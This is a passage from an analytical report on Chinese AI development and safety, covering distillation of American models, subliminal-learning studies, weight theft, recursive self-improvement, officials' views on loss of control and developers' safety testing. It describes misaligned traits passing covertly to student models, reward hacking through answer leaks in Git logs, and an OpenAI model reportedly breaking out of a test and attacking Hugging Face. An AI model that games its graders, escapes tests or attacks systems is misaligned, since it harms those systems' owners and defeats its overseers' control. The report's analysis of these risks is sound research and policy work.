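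Anthropic has an interest here because it competes with these companies and supports export controls, and outsiders can't check the account data behind its accusations. But other evidence points the same way. OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation, as Ruberry reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026). Journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents for Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), and found increasingly sophisticated use of American models' output.

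China's commerce ministry called the American government's accusations "groundless and legally unsound". Tian Feng, who used to head a research institute at SenseTime, told Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry distils models and that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" (*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). He is right that distillation is common, but that doesn't answer the charge of using false accounts. Alibaba had not replied to the reporters' request for comment.

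ByteDance seems to have chosen differently. In 2023, it reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). It is not among the seven developers Anthropic accused.

### How far distillation can carry a follower

Three American security agencies went further than Anthropic in a joint advisory in September. They wrote, in a passage quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of Chinese companies' development strategy. The public evidence does not establish that distillation is that central.

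Epoch AI studied DeepSeek's distillation of R1 into smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series. Distillation reduced the pretraining computation needed to reach a given score by several orders of magnitude on a standard mathematics benchmark, but by only a few times on graduate-level science questions. After also considering wider sets of tasks, Epoch concluded that distillation probably multiplies a developer's effective computing power by several times, but less than ten.

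Several things limit distillation. A student much smaller than its teacher can't hold all the same skills. R1 scored 71.5 per cent on the science questions, while its 32-billion-parameter student scored 62.1 and its 1.5-billion-parameter student 33.8. Students may also do well on benchmarks that resemble their training data and badly elsewhere, which would help explain why Chinese models fall further behind on private tests. Strong reasoning seems to require trial-and-error learning in addition to distillation. Finally, distillation requires access to the teacher, and Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil its Mythos models, which are not on general sale.

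Epoch published this in April, and the amounts of data collected have grown since. It estimated that MiniMax might have collected 100 billion tokens from its 13 million exchanges, while about 4 billion had been enough to distil R1. If Alibaba's exchanges were as long on average, it collected more than a trillion tokens. More data of the same kind brings diminishing returns, but Epoch's estimate may now be somewhat low.

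American companies' defences against distillation could soon show how much it matters. Anthropic said in October that new safeguards left distillers with 90 to 99 per cent less data, according to EconoTimes. If that holds and other American companies do the same, the gap should widen within a model generation or two, provided Chinese developers rely mainly on distillation. The November chip rule could also widen the gap at about the same time, which will make the cause harder to identify.

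### What a distilled model inherits

If Claude is reasonably well aligned, a model trained on millions of its answers might seem likely to be well aligned too. By the same reasoning, a teacher model with a hidden flaw might pass it on to models trained on its answers all over the world.

In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues showed that a student model can pick up traits that appear nowhere in its training data. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). The researchers tell a teacher model that it loves cats, for example, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They delete every answer that contains anything except numbers. Then they train the student, a fresh copy of the original model, on the remaining answers without the instruction about cats. When they ask for its favourite animal, the student often picks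 cats. The same procedure can pass on misaligned and unsafe behaviour, according to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026).

Cloud and colleagues found that this worked mainly when the student started from the same weights the teacher had before it was given its trait. A training step that makes such a student imitate the teacher on any task, even a meaningless one, tends to move all its weights in the teacher's direction. In an extreme case, described in *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment*, Chauhan and Shah (2026) trained a small network only to match its teacher's responses to random noise. The network learned to recognise handwritten digits, but only if it had started from the same weights as its teacher.

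Claude and Qwen have different starting points, so it matters how strict this condition is. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested it on small language models whose pretraining they could compare exactly. They counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than every student in a control group did. When teacher and student were the same model, 97 per cent of students did so, and among those the typical increase in the animal's probability was 35 percentage points. When the two had different starting weights and had been trained on their text in a different order, 19 per cent did so, and the typical increase was 0.8 points. The effect can therefore occur without a shared starting point, but it is then usually tiny.

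It is unclear how much this matters in practice. The effect vanished when Nief and colleagues trained all of a student's weights instead of a small add-on, although Tang and colleagues still saw it. It also depended heavily on the wording around a question. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers after training, up from 9 per cent before, but in only 13 per cent when the researchers removed the standard opening instruction.

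Concern grows with the amount of data, because students trained on more of a teacher's answers can pick up more of its hidden traits. In *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a teacher model an "evil" instruction and trained students on its answers to unrelated, harmless-looking tasks. Students trained on 10,000 examples gave unsafe answers to 11 per cent of test questions, compared with 34 per cent for those trained on 40,000 and 2 per cent for a control group. Some traits also passed between different model families. The campaigns that Anthropic describes involved far more exchanges than the study used.

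Hidden transfer is still an unlikely way for Claude's good qualities to reach Qwen. The student mostly learns what the answers show, and Chinese developers mainly collected answers about programming and using software tools. Training on good programs makes the student more competent but teaches it little about the motives behind them. The developer then continues with its own reinforcement learning, which can introduce new reward hacking even if the teacher behaved well. Some of the teacher's protection also comes from separate systems that watch for dangerous requests and block accounts, so training on its answers doesn't transfer that protection.

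Distillation seems to transfer capabilities more easily than safeguards. In its own experiments, Anthropic found that distillation could help a model develop dangerous biological or hacking skills even when the exchanges contained little about either subject, while Claude's safeguards did not carry over. Hidden traits are most worrying when developers distil one of their own models into another version of the same model, because the two share a starting point.

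### Theft of weights and research secrets

Stealing a model's weights would immediately close the gap with that model. The weights are a file, and a thief who copies it gets the result of all the owner's computing, experiments and staff work. A model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, with 2.8 trillion parameters, takes up about 2.8 terabytes at one byte per parameter and fits on a single hard drive. Unlike distillation, theft could also reach models that American companies use internally and do not sell.

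The little public evidence on how well companies protect their weights is not reassuring. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the research organisation RAND listed 38 ways to steal a model and judged that companies could not yet withstand a determined attempt by the most capable states. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres while working with Chinese companies. The accusations against Chinese developers in the distillation dispute concern models' outputs, not theft of their weights.

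Stolen weights would retain the original model's alignment, good or bad, which a distilled copy would not. The thief could then train the safeguards away, but would still need enough chips to run the model widely and to build the next one. A single theft would therefore give a smaller lasting benefit to a country short of chips. Stolen research methods would help less at first, but they could save a follower months of experiments and would remain useful for later models.

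### If AI does the research

In April 2026, Epoch AI thought AI was speeding up AI developers' research noticeably but not decisively, and expected this to change within a few years. Developers with more chips can run more automated researchers, so the gap in capability could grow even if the gap in computing power did not.

A simple model shows what this depends on. Suppose the leader's own research adds 14 points a year on Epoch's capability index, and the follower's adds 7 because it has fewer chips. The follower also copies. Each year it gains *k* extra points for every point by which it trails. The distance stops changing when copying exactly makes up for the follower's slower research:

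distance = (leader's own gain − follower's own gain) / *k*

If *k* is 1, the gap settles at 7 points, or six months of progress at the leader's speed, which is close to the present gap. Suppose automation triples the leader's own gain but only doubles the follower's, because it gives a bigger boost to developers with more computing power.

| Case | Leader's own gain per year | Follower's own gain per year | *k* | Distance in points | Gap in months |
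|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 14 | 7 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Automation, same copying | 42 | 14 | 1 | 28 | 8 |
| Automation, leader keeps secrets | 42 | 14 | 0.5 | 56 | 16 |
| Automation, methods leak quickly | 42 | 14 | 4 | 7 | 2 |

The numbers are invented, and each distance takes time to build up. If copying stayed unchanged, the distance would be about 20 points after one year and would eventually reach 28. The gap would grow by only two months, but the final distance would be larger than the one between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

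The last case could arise if automated researchers became very good at working out a rival's methods from its papers and products. Followers can also pay to use the leader's automated researchers. According to Anthropic, Alibaba used Claude to help design model architectures and training environments, and Zhipu used it to improve its training pipeline.

A leader can restrict that kind of help, and American companies already keep some of their strongest models off general sale. Automated researchers also need chips for their experiments, so the gap seems more likely to widen than narrow over the next year or two, unless someone steals the weights.

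## What Chinese developers and officials say about superintelligence

How quickly Chinese companies automate AI research will depend partly on what they are trying to build. Thompson (2026) recalls in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted China was not "AGI-pilled", slang for being convinced that AGI is coming and acting on that belief. Statements by Chinese developers and officials in 2025 and 2026 have weakened this view, but most concern AGI, and few commit anyone to building superintelligence.

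### Wide adoption or superintelligence

In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out "AI+", a programme to spread AI through the economy, government and everyday life. *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig, 2026) lists its six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. The projects include factory software, smart cars, elderly care and disaster response. None of the six areas is about building superintelligence.

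The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that Chinese policy favours this kind of wide adoption over a race to superintelligence. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar argument, and attributes the companies' choices to both industry shortages and Beijing's priorities. Some prominent people in China describe its aims the same way. According to Qian's ChinaTalk article *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Huawei's founder Ren Zhengfei says that China wants AI for practical development problems, while Americans pursue AGI to answer philosophical questions.

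People who think China wants AGI can point to the government's 15th Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, which calls on the country to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The Chinese term (通用人工智能) can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian accepts that reading for official texts from 2017. But the new plan lists general-purpose large models separately, so the term now probably means AGI. The term does not appear in the plan's executive summary, though, and "explore" is weak wording compared with the plan's many targets.

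Several companies have been more explicit:

- DeepSeek has named AGI as its aim since it was founded in 2023. In 2025 its founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that it was betting on three routes: mathematics and code, natural language, and models that handle images and sound as well as text.
- Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, gave a speech in September 2025 under the title "Roadmap to Artificial Superintelligence", which NBC News' *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* treats as a sign of a change in China's approach.
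- Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie told staff in July 2026 that the company would concentrate on four things over the next two years: long tasks, autonomous groups of agents, "complete self-training" and safety governance. 字母榜's *中国最像Anthropic的公司，要移走“三座大山”* (2026), a Chinese technology column, describes the letter in detail.
- Tang went on to call recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and warned that it would create new risks for human oversight, according to Li (2026), in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI*, published that November.
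- Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea" in 2026.

Company statements like these are partly publicity. Wu's speech helped drive Alibaba's shares to historic levels. Two days before Tang's letter, Zhipu had sold new shares worth HK$31.4 billion (about $4 billion) and promised investors it would spend the money by the end of 2027. The sale gave Tang a reason to sound ambitious, but it also raised enough money for Zhipu to carry out at least part of the plan.

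The two sides of the dispute mostly describe different people. Government policy puts adoption first and AGI research far behind, while several leading companies openly pursue AGI. The companies can also present one aim as the other. Qian finds that state-backed laboratories justify AGI research as part of "AI+", whose science programme includes automated research and development. China could therefore move a long way towards superintelligence without its leaders deciding to build it.

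### Self-improvement through the physical world

Many American researchers expect recursive self-improvement to happen mainly in software. The whole process would run on chips, so a developer could speed it up by running more copies of the AI. If each round of improvement made the next one faster, capability could rise enormously within months.

Qian finds that many Chinese scientists describe a different loop, which includes the physical world. Zhang Peng, Zhipu's chief executive, outlined a version of it shortly before the company's stock market listing in January 2026:

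1. Developers train a model on images and other data as well as text.
2. The model learns to predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Researchers call this ability a world model.
3. Developers connect the system to a robot, and it acts. AI that acts through a body in this way is called embodied AI.
4. Training uses the results to adjust the model, which then acts again.

Wu gives a similar reason why the physical world is necessary. Text contains only what people have already expressed, so a model that learns from a fixed collection of it will eventually run out of new things to learn, while a system that acts can generate its own evidence. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI research at Tsinghua University in the 1980s, expects AGI to arrive in three stages, as AI interacts first with people, then with virtual worlds and finally with the physical world.

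A development loop that depends on robots would be much slower than one that runs in software. A developer with enough chips can run a thousand copies of a software experiment overnight, but a robot experiment can go only as fast as objects move, and robots wear out. If superintelligence required robots, people would have more time to notice that a system was misaligned and correct it before it became too capable to control.

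That would be a poor reason for complacency, though, because the companies don't have to follow the scientists' theory. DeepSeek shows no clear interest in robots, and Zhipu treats programming agents as central. Qian also suspects that the shortage of chips makes the physical route more attractive, since it relies on China's strength in manufacturing. If so, Chinese developers might lose interest in that route if they got more chips or saw an American company succeed with software alone.

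Some Chinese developers already do much of what Americans would call recursive self-improvement. In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, reported that its system fed records of its own work back into training and had found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Finding such designs is easier than showing that they still help in a large model. In February 2026, MiniMax said that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. Neither organisation mentioned recursive self-improvement, and Qian concludes that foreign analysts who search Chinese documents for the term will miss the activity.

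The reticence has since faded. Tang and Tencent's chief AI scientist both use the idea openly, and 钛媒体's *RSI来了，AGI还远吗？*, from December 2026, describes recursive self-improvement as the year's most disputed buzzword and a new fashion among AI start-ups. Laboratories were working on it before they used the term, which supports Qian's advice to watch what they build.

### Belief in AGI without belief in superintelligence

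In the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Jacques Thibodeau, who writes about AI safety in China, says he has the impression that Chinese companies are becoming "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they are coming to expect artificial general intelligence but not artificial superintelligence. He suspects that this outlook shapes how they think about risk. A developer that expects AI to match a good employee will worry about reliability, misuse and jobs, but is less likely to worry about permanently losing control than one that expects AI to outthink the whole company.

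Tang's letter fits this description well. 字母榜 explains his plans by comparing today's model to a knowledgeable consultant and the future one to an employee who can work alone for weeks. For example, an AI system used for hacking need not be more talented than the best human hackers, because it can work around the clock in thousands of copies. Groups of agents would then cooperate as a company does, with some planning, some writing code and some checking the others' work. Graylin reports a similar definition of AGI from Chinese labs.

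Alibaba is the clearest exception, since Wu made superintelligence the stated goal and expects AI to improve itself beyond what its training contained. But Alibaba sells cloud computing and benefits when investors expect AI to need ever more of it. The speech is stronger evidence that Alibaba's leaders find the idea useful than that they expect superintelligence soon.

The idea of superintelligence has reached Chinese readers. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026) covers 61 Chinese articles and posts about four American essays that predict superintelligence within a few years. Two of the essays probably reached more than a million Chinese readers each, and 85 per cent of the articles and posts reported the arguments without taking a position. In August 2026 two columnists wrote in Yicai Global's *How Far Are We From Artificial Superintelligence?*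 that leading developers around the world were turning from AGI to superintelligence, but that many obstacles remained.

Thibodeau's judgement therefore holds for most of the companies' public statements, with Alibaba as a partial exception. This offers limited reassurance, because a system that successfully trains itself will not stop at human level just because its developers designed it to do an employee's work, and a company that had not expected the system to go further would probably be less prepared.

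### What Chinese scientists say about the danger

Some of China's best-known AI scientists take loss of control seriously. The most outspoken is Zeng Yi, who heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He told the Party newspaper People's Daily (人民日报, 2026) that reinforcement learning from people's ratings would very likely fail to align superintelligence. He said he would rather slow down slightly and get the foundations of safety right. At a forum in Beijing that July, he said the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction had always existed, according to 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026).

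Zeng's preferred solution is less convincing than his diagnosis. He hopes that superintelligence will develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism instead of relying only on rules that people instil in it. But developers would still need to tell real altruism from an imitation that training had rewarded, and they have no way to do that.

Other leading scientists are less consistent. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* follows three of them over several years. Huang Tiejun, chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, signed the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. He later said that the right response to a sharp spear was to build a stronger shield, and his academy has produced little safety research. He has long expected AGI in about 2045, far later than most American developers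 expect it.

Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, argues that safety and capability should advance at the same rate. He calls this the "AI-45° Law", after the 45-degree line that represents equal progress on a graph. The rule doesn't specify how to measure the two in the same units. Zhang Bo sees a conflict between intelligence and control, because a machine needs some freedom to become intelligent. In 2022 he said that people had already lost control of neural networks while the machines were still rudimentary. He meant that their behaviour was unreliable and hard to explain, not that nobody could switch them off.

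Joint statements by Chinese and foreign scientists sometimes address dangers nearer than superintelligence. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met Western colleagues in London in April 2026. According to 清华大学智能产业研究院's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026), their statement was about AI-enabled attacks. The signatories warned that groups with limited technical skill could acquire some of the hacking abilities of states within a year.

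The three scientists mostly spoke in Chinese to Chinese audiences, with no promotion abroad, so Logogram considers it unlikely that their statements were meant only to reassure foreigners, as some foreign readers suspect. But public figures in China rarely contradict an established Party position, so their remarks are most informative on questions the leadership has not settled. Superintelligence still seems to be one of these, since AI Frontiers finds no coherent state-led account of it in the Chinese media.

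### How officials rank the danger

In November 2025, CAICT, the research academy under the industry ministry, published a 58-page report that is one of the few official documents to compare loss of control with other risks. According to Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, CAICT set its priorities by considering how severe the harm would be, how likely it was and how mature the technology was.

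| Risk | Severity | Likelihood | Maturity of the technology | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms already visible in current systems | High | High | Already in use | High |
| Data leaks from chatbots in some industries | Relatively low | High | High | Medium |
| Loss of control and self-awareness in AGI | Very high | Low in the near term | Low | Medium to low |

CAICT recommended long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control, but its method of prioritising risks can understate the risk from superintelligence. A 1 per cent chance of a disaster ten thousand times as bad as a data leak has an expected loss 100 times that of a certain leak. The method also gives lower priority to risks from immature technology, which delays work on them until the technology exists, although alignment methods have to be ready before then.

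The report is research and advice that companies do not have to follow, but its four authors are close to the regulators. According to ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, they have ties to CAICT, the industry ministry, the Ministry of Public Security and an industry alliance. They list failures of "value alignment" among the unknown risks of more capable models. Ding had earlier noticed that CAICT's own safety tests were becoming narrower. The first round, in April 2024, included questions about a model's desire for power, while the published results for early 2025 covered only hallucinations (false statements presented as fact).

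TC260, the standards committee, has covered loss of control in its AI Safety Governance Framework since the first version in September 2024. That version includes the possibility that AI could acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans. In the second version, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles. A third version followed in September 2026. The framework influences the standards TC260 writes later, but it is only guidance, and companies are not legally required to follow it.

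Security officials have other priorities. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the internet regulator's journal in September 2026. The first of the six major risks he listed was a direct threat to "our political security, institutional security, and ideological security" (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). Chen feared that hostile groups would use AI to produce political rumours cheaply and in bulk. He also named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking.

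The order of Chen's list partly reflects his job, since his ministry exists to protect the Party's rule, and the list shouldn't be taken as the whole government's view of AI risk. But Chen also set out the general policy. In Cowhig's translation, he calls AI a strategic industry in which innovation is the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". This wording suggests that he doesn't want AI development to slow down.

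Chinese officials may also worry less about rogue AI because they trust their own power to stop it. Lily Kuo writes in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that they would probably switch the system off, black out the internet and detain the people responsible. These measures could work against a system that misbehaved openly on servers in China, but they would do little about one that behaved well until it was hard to stop, or about copies of an open-weight model running in other countries.

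### The warning in Qiushi

The strongest official language so far appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's main theoretical journal. In *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (2026) ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"), an author named as Qing Yuan writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing adds that during an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect, and major risks to human survival could even arise.

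By November 2026, the idea that AI could threaten human survival had appeared in the Party's own journal. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet, Thibodeau reports. It also fits Sheehan's account of how Chinese AI policy develops, in which academics and journalists take up foreign debates and ideas gradually pass from them to officials. A year earlier, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the internet regulator organises, had written of risks to "even human survival", but the official summaries of the conference's main sessions did not mention AI safety.

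Sceptics can argue that the article is the journal's view and does not announce a new policy. Some Chinese readers take 智能爆发 more loosely, as closer to "intelligence burst". The translation matters less because Qing also describes AI with its own goals and a threat to human survival, which is what alignment researchers fear from an intelligence explosion.

The rest of the article gives the sceptics more support. The warning comes at the end of a paragraph about deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing then spends much longer on poor countries' lack of AI, slow international negotiations and unilateral export controls. The article calls for international cooperation but not a slowdown. Beijing already wanted more cooperation and fewer export controls, and a danger that no country can handle alone is a good argument for both. The journal also published the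 issue three days before Xi met President Trump in Shenzhen.

Other publications from the same publisher show that the Party's position was unsettled in 2026. In June, *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), in *Qiushi*'s sister magazine 红旗文稿, included an essay by Yang Jianlei, who described AI as a tool of production and warned that panic about machines replacing people could lead to strategic misjudgement. On 19 July, 求是网's *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference, listed biased algorithms, narrow information and misuse of data as the emerging risks.

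Five days later, just after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, the same website published an article with a different tone. Zhong Yan (2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, began by saying that what people had long worried about had finally happened. Zhong explained how an AI system could cause a catastrophe without malice, by pursuing a single goal too well, and wrote that more and more people saw loss of control as a real risk. Zhong also insisted that refusing to develop AI was not the answer, and blamed the United States for paying too little attention to safety.

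The July incident therefore seems to have made loss of control an acceptable subject in the Party press, partly because the model involved was American. The warning then appeared in the journal itself, in the November article, but the article does not require any ministry or company to act differently.

### What would show a change of aim

The texts differ greatly in how binding they are. Binding rules are the strongest evidence, and only one of the measures below will become binding. In *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, an August commentary in People's Daily, Meng Fanzhe (2026) notes that the authorities have ordered a mandatory national standard on basic safety requirements for AI agents. Because *anquan* has a broad meaning, the standard could cover anything from data leaks to loss of control.

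| Text | Kind of evidence | Who has to act on it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard on AI agents | Binding rule, once in force | Companies that the standard covers |
| Five-year plan and "AI+" | National policy | Ministries and local governments |
| TC260's framework | Guidance | Nobody |
| CAICT's report | Research and advice | Nobody |
| Chen's essay | Signal from a minister | Nobody directly, though officials will take note |
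| *Qiushi* article | Signal from the Party press | Nobody directly |
| Tang's letter | Company strategy and publicity | Zhipu's staff |
| Wu's speech | Company publicity | Nobody directly |

If Beijing decided to pursue superintelligence, the best evidence would be how it used scarce resources. It might direct chips from many companies to one laboratory, or move them from serving users to automated research. It might also stop companies from publishing their strongest models, although fear of misuse could lead to the same restriction. A future plan that named superintelligence would also be evidence, but Qian's examples suggest that the work could be well advanced by then.

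A change in a company's aims would be visible in its spending before anyone announced it in a speech. The most telling figure would be the share of its computing power used by AI systems doing AI research, but no Chinese company publishes this. Keeping the best models for internal use would be another sign.

Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, proposed in 2025 that the State Council should have legal power to suspend the development or use of especially dangerous AI. Adopting that proposal, or requiring developers to test for loss of control before release, would be much stronger evidence that officials are seriously worried about it than another article in *Qiushi*. A smaller sign could come from CAICT, which has published a safety report each year since 2023. Its existing ranking of loss of control predates the escape of OpenAI's models, so its next report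 will show whether the incident changed its estimate of the likelihood.

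## How Chinese developers test and limit their models

Chinese law requires developers to test public chatbots for forbidden content, but no national law requires them to test whether a model could break into computer networks, resist being switched off or help someone build a biological weapon. Each company decides how much of this testing to do, and until the summer of 2026 most published little or nothing about it.

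### What the law requires

Under TC260's 2024 requirements, a company must assess the *anquan* of a public chatbot before launch. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The list begins with content that threatens state power or national unity, and also includes discrimination, trade secrets, privacy and unreliable answers. Reviewers check a sample of at least 1,000 answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. The chatbot must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 per cent of a set of permitted ones.

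TC260's requirements have since become a national standard, which is formally voluntary. But regulators use it to judge whether a company has obeyed the binding rules, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from an American non-profit focused on catastrophic risks. Penalties for breaking the binding rules include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and suspension of the service.

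The institute found no binding national rule or standard that explicitly addresses the risks of frontier models. A draft standard in Shanghai lists deception, self-replication and help with biological or chemical weapons among the dangerous capabilities of large models, but its testing requirements cover only cyberattacks. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* cites an interview with the legal scholar Zhang Linghan on the same gap. Chinese rules don't require regular red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and rely mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government.

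Some content-control tools are also useful for preventing misuse. A company that can filter questions about separatism can train a similar filter for questions about nerve agents. But these filters check a model's text, so they are less suited to preventing loss of control, which depends more on the actions an agent takes when nobody has asked it for anything forbidden.

Content control could make alignment harder. CAICT and the payments company Ant Group tested DeepSeek's R1 and found sensitive material in 6 per cent of its reasoning, the text a model writes before it answers. They called this a new type of content security risk. Alignment researchers read the same text for signs that a model plans to cheat. If developers train models to keep politically sensitive material out of their reasoning, the models may learn to leave out other revealing material too. For this reason, OpenAI has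 urged developers to be cautious with this kind of training.

### What companies have promised

In May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among them. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the risk below that level.

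In spring 2026, more than a year after the deadline it had agreed to in Seoul, Zhipu told the Future of Life Institute that it had not published a framework. It said it had an internal plan for keeping AGI safe and controllable, but had not released it because the field was changing quickly and many solutions were uncertain. The French company Mistral, which also signed in Seoul, had no framework either.

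China's AI Industry Alliance, which works under CAICT, organised a domestic version of the Seoul commitments in December 2024. Seventeen companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the text closely follows the Seoul commitments. Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 with slightly more emphasis on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was not among them. AI Frontiers concluded that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them.

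Few companies report on the domestic pledge, so it is harder to tell how far they have kept it. Zhipu and Alibaba have dedicated safety teams, but as of June 2026 neither they nor DeepSeek had published a safety framework. In February 2026, thirteen companies made further commitments, these covering AI agents.

### What companies publish about their tests

Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.7 describes how nine biologists and two chemists tried to get the model's help with known weapons, and how the company tested whether the model could automate AI research. The Future of Life Institute looked for similar information about the leading Chinese models of spring 2026 and found no results on biological, chemical or hacking risks for DeepSeek V4 or Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max. Zhipu reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding flaws in real software, but presented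 the score as an achievement rather than a risk.

DeepSeek had been more open in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. The company tested R1 on public safety benchmarks and its own questions, with and without the filters it uses on its service. It rated the unfiltered model's safety as moderate, about the same as that of OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. It also acknowledged that a jailbreak, a prompt written to bypass a model's safeguards, could make R1 produce dangerous material such as instructions for making explosives.

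Those tests mostly concerned harmful answers. The South China Morning Post reported in 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek was also testing its models for self-replication and the ability to carry out cyberattacks, but the company did not publish the results. DeepSeek released V3.2 that December, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* found no sign that the company had tested the model's safety beforehand. If the earlier report was right, DeepSeek may have run tests and kept them private, but outsiders can't tell whether it did or check whether any such tests were good.

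### Steps taken in 2026

Zhipu made the clearest change in August. It announced GLM-5.3 but held back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Zhipu said the model had beaten Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one cybersecurity benchmark, according to Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026). Zhipu used the two weeks to test the model with selected security companies and strengthen its safeguards, then published the weights.

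OpenAI and Anthropic limit access to their most capable hacking models for much longer than two weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* explains that organisations have to register before using them. Delaying the release of a model's weights by two weeks gives defenders a short head start and lets the developer find obvious problems, but the developer can't take the weights back after releasing them. Zhipu did at least repeat the delay with GLM-5.4 in November.

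Zhipu may not have acted entirely on its own initiative. Reuters reported in July that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models, and the options included a ban on public release, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). If Zhipu expected such a ban, it would have had good reason to show that it could manage releases responsibly.

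Other developers took smaller steps:

- Moonshot placed limits on Kimi's use for cyber offence, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported in October. Kimi K3's own safeguards had not stopped it from attempting the hacking tests in July.
- DeepSeek worked on reducing reward hacking by agents, according to the same newsletter. This is closer to alignment than most of the other measures, because reward hacking can teach a model to cheat in general.
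- Tencent had two outside firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test Hy4 before its release in November.
- ByteDance created a department for AI data and safety, on the same level as the teams that build its models and run Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok.

The ByteDance department may have less to do with safety than its name suggests. According to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026), it grew out of a data team, and its work includes finding, generating and cleaning training data. Its head, Wang Yinglei, previously oversaw platform responsibility and livestreaming at TikTok. Better data can make a model safer, but ByteDance would need this work even if it cared only about capability.

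### Staff and training environments

Few people seem to do this work. Kevin Lin and Sarah Sun, who run an AI safety community in China, estimate in *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (2026) that the main Chinese developers each have only 5 to 10 people working on alignment and harm reduction. Their estimate is informal, based partly on conversations with employees, and they are seeking funding to do such work themselves. Zhipu gave a similar figure, telling the Future of Life Institute that its Safety Center had more than ten technical staff, who work on immediate problems such as jailbreaks and filters.

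Lin and Sun worry most about the environments developers use for reinforcement learning. An environment contains a task, the files and tools the model can use, and an automatic grader. Chinese developers buy many of theirs from domestic suppliers, and some are badly made. Xiaomi published the environments for its MiMo v2.6 model, and two-thirds of them leaked information through their Git logs, which record how a program has changed. If a log contains the fix the model is supposed to write, the model can copy it and get full marks.

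A model that trains on thousands of such tasks learns to look for the leak first. Lin and Sun fear that this habit leads to more dangerous behaviour elsewhere. They say companies assign too few people to the problem because project leaders want senior researchers to work on capability, and because staff widely regard delays as too expensive. American developers also struggle with reward hacking, and the leak in Xiaomi's environments doesn't show that Chinese environments are worse on average. But a leak like this is easy to fix compared with most alignment problems, so leaving it unfixed suggests that fixing it was a low priority.

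### What outside testers found

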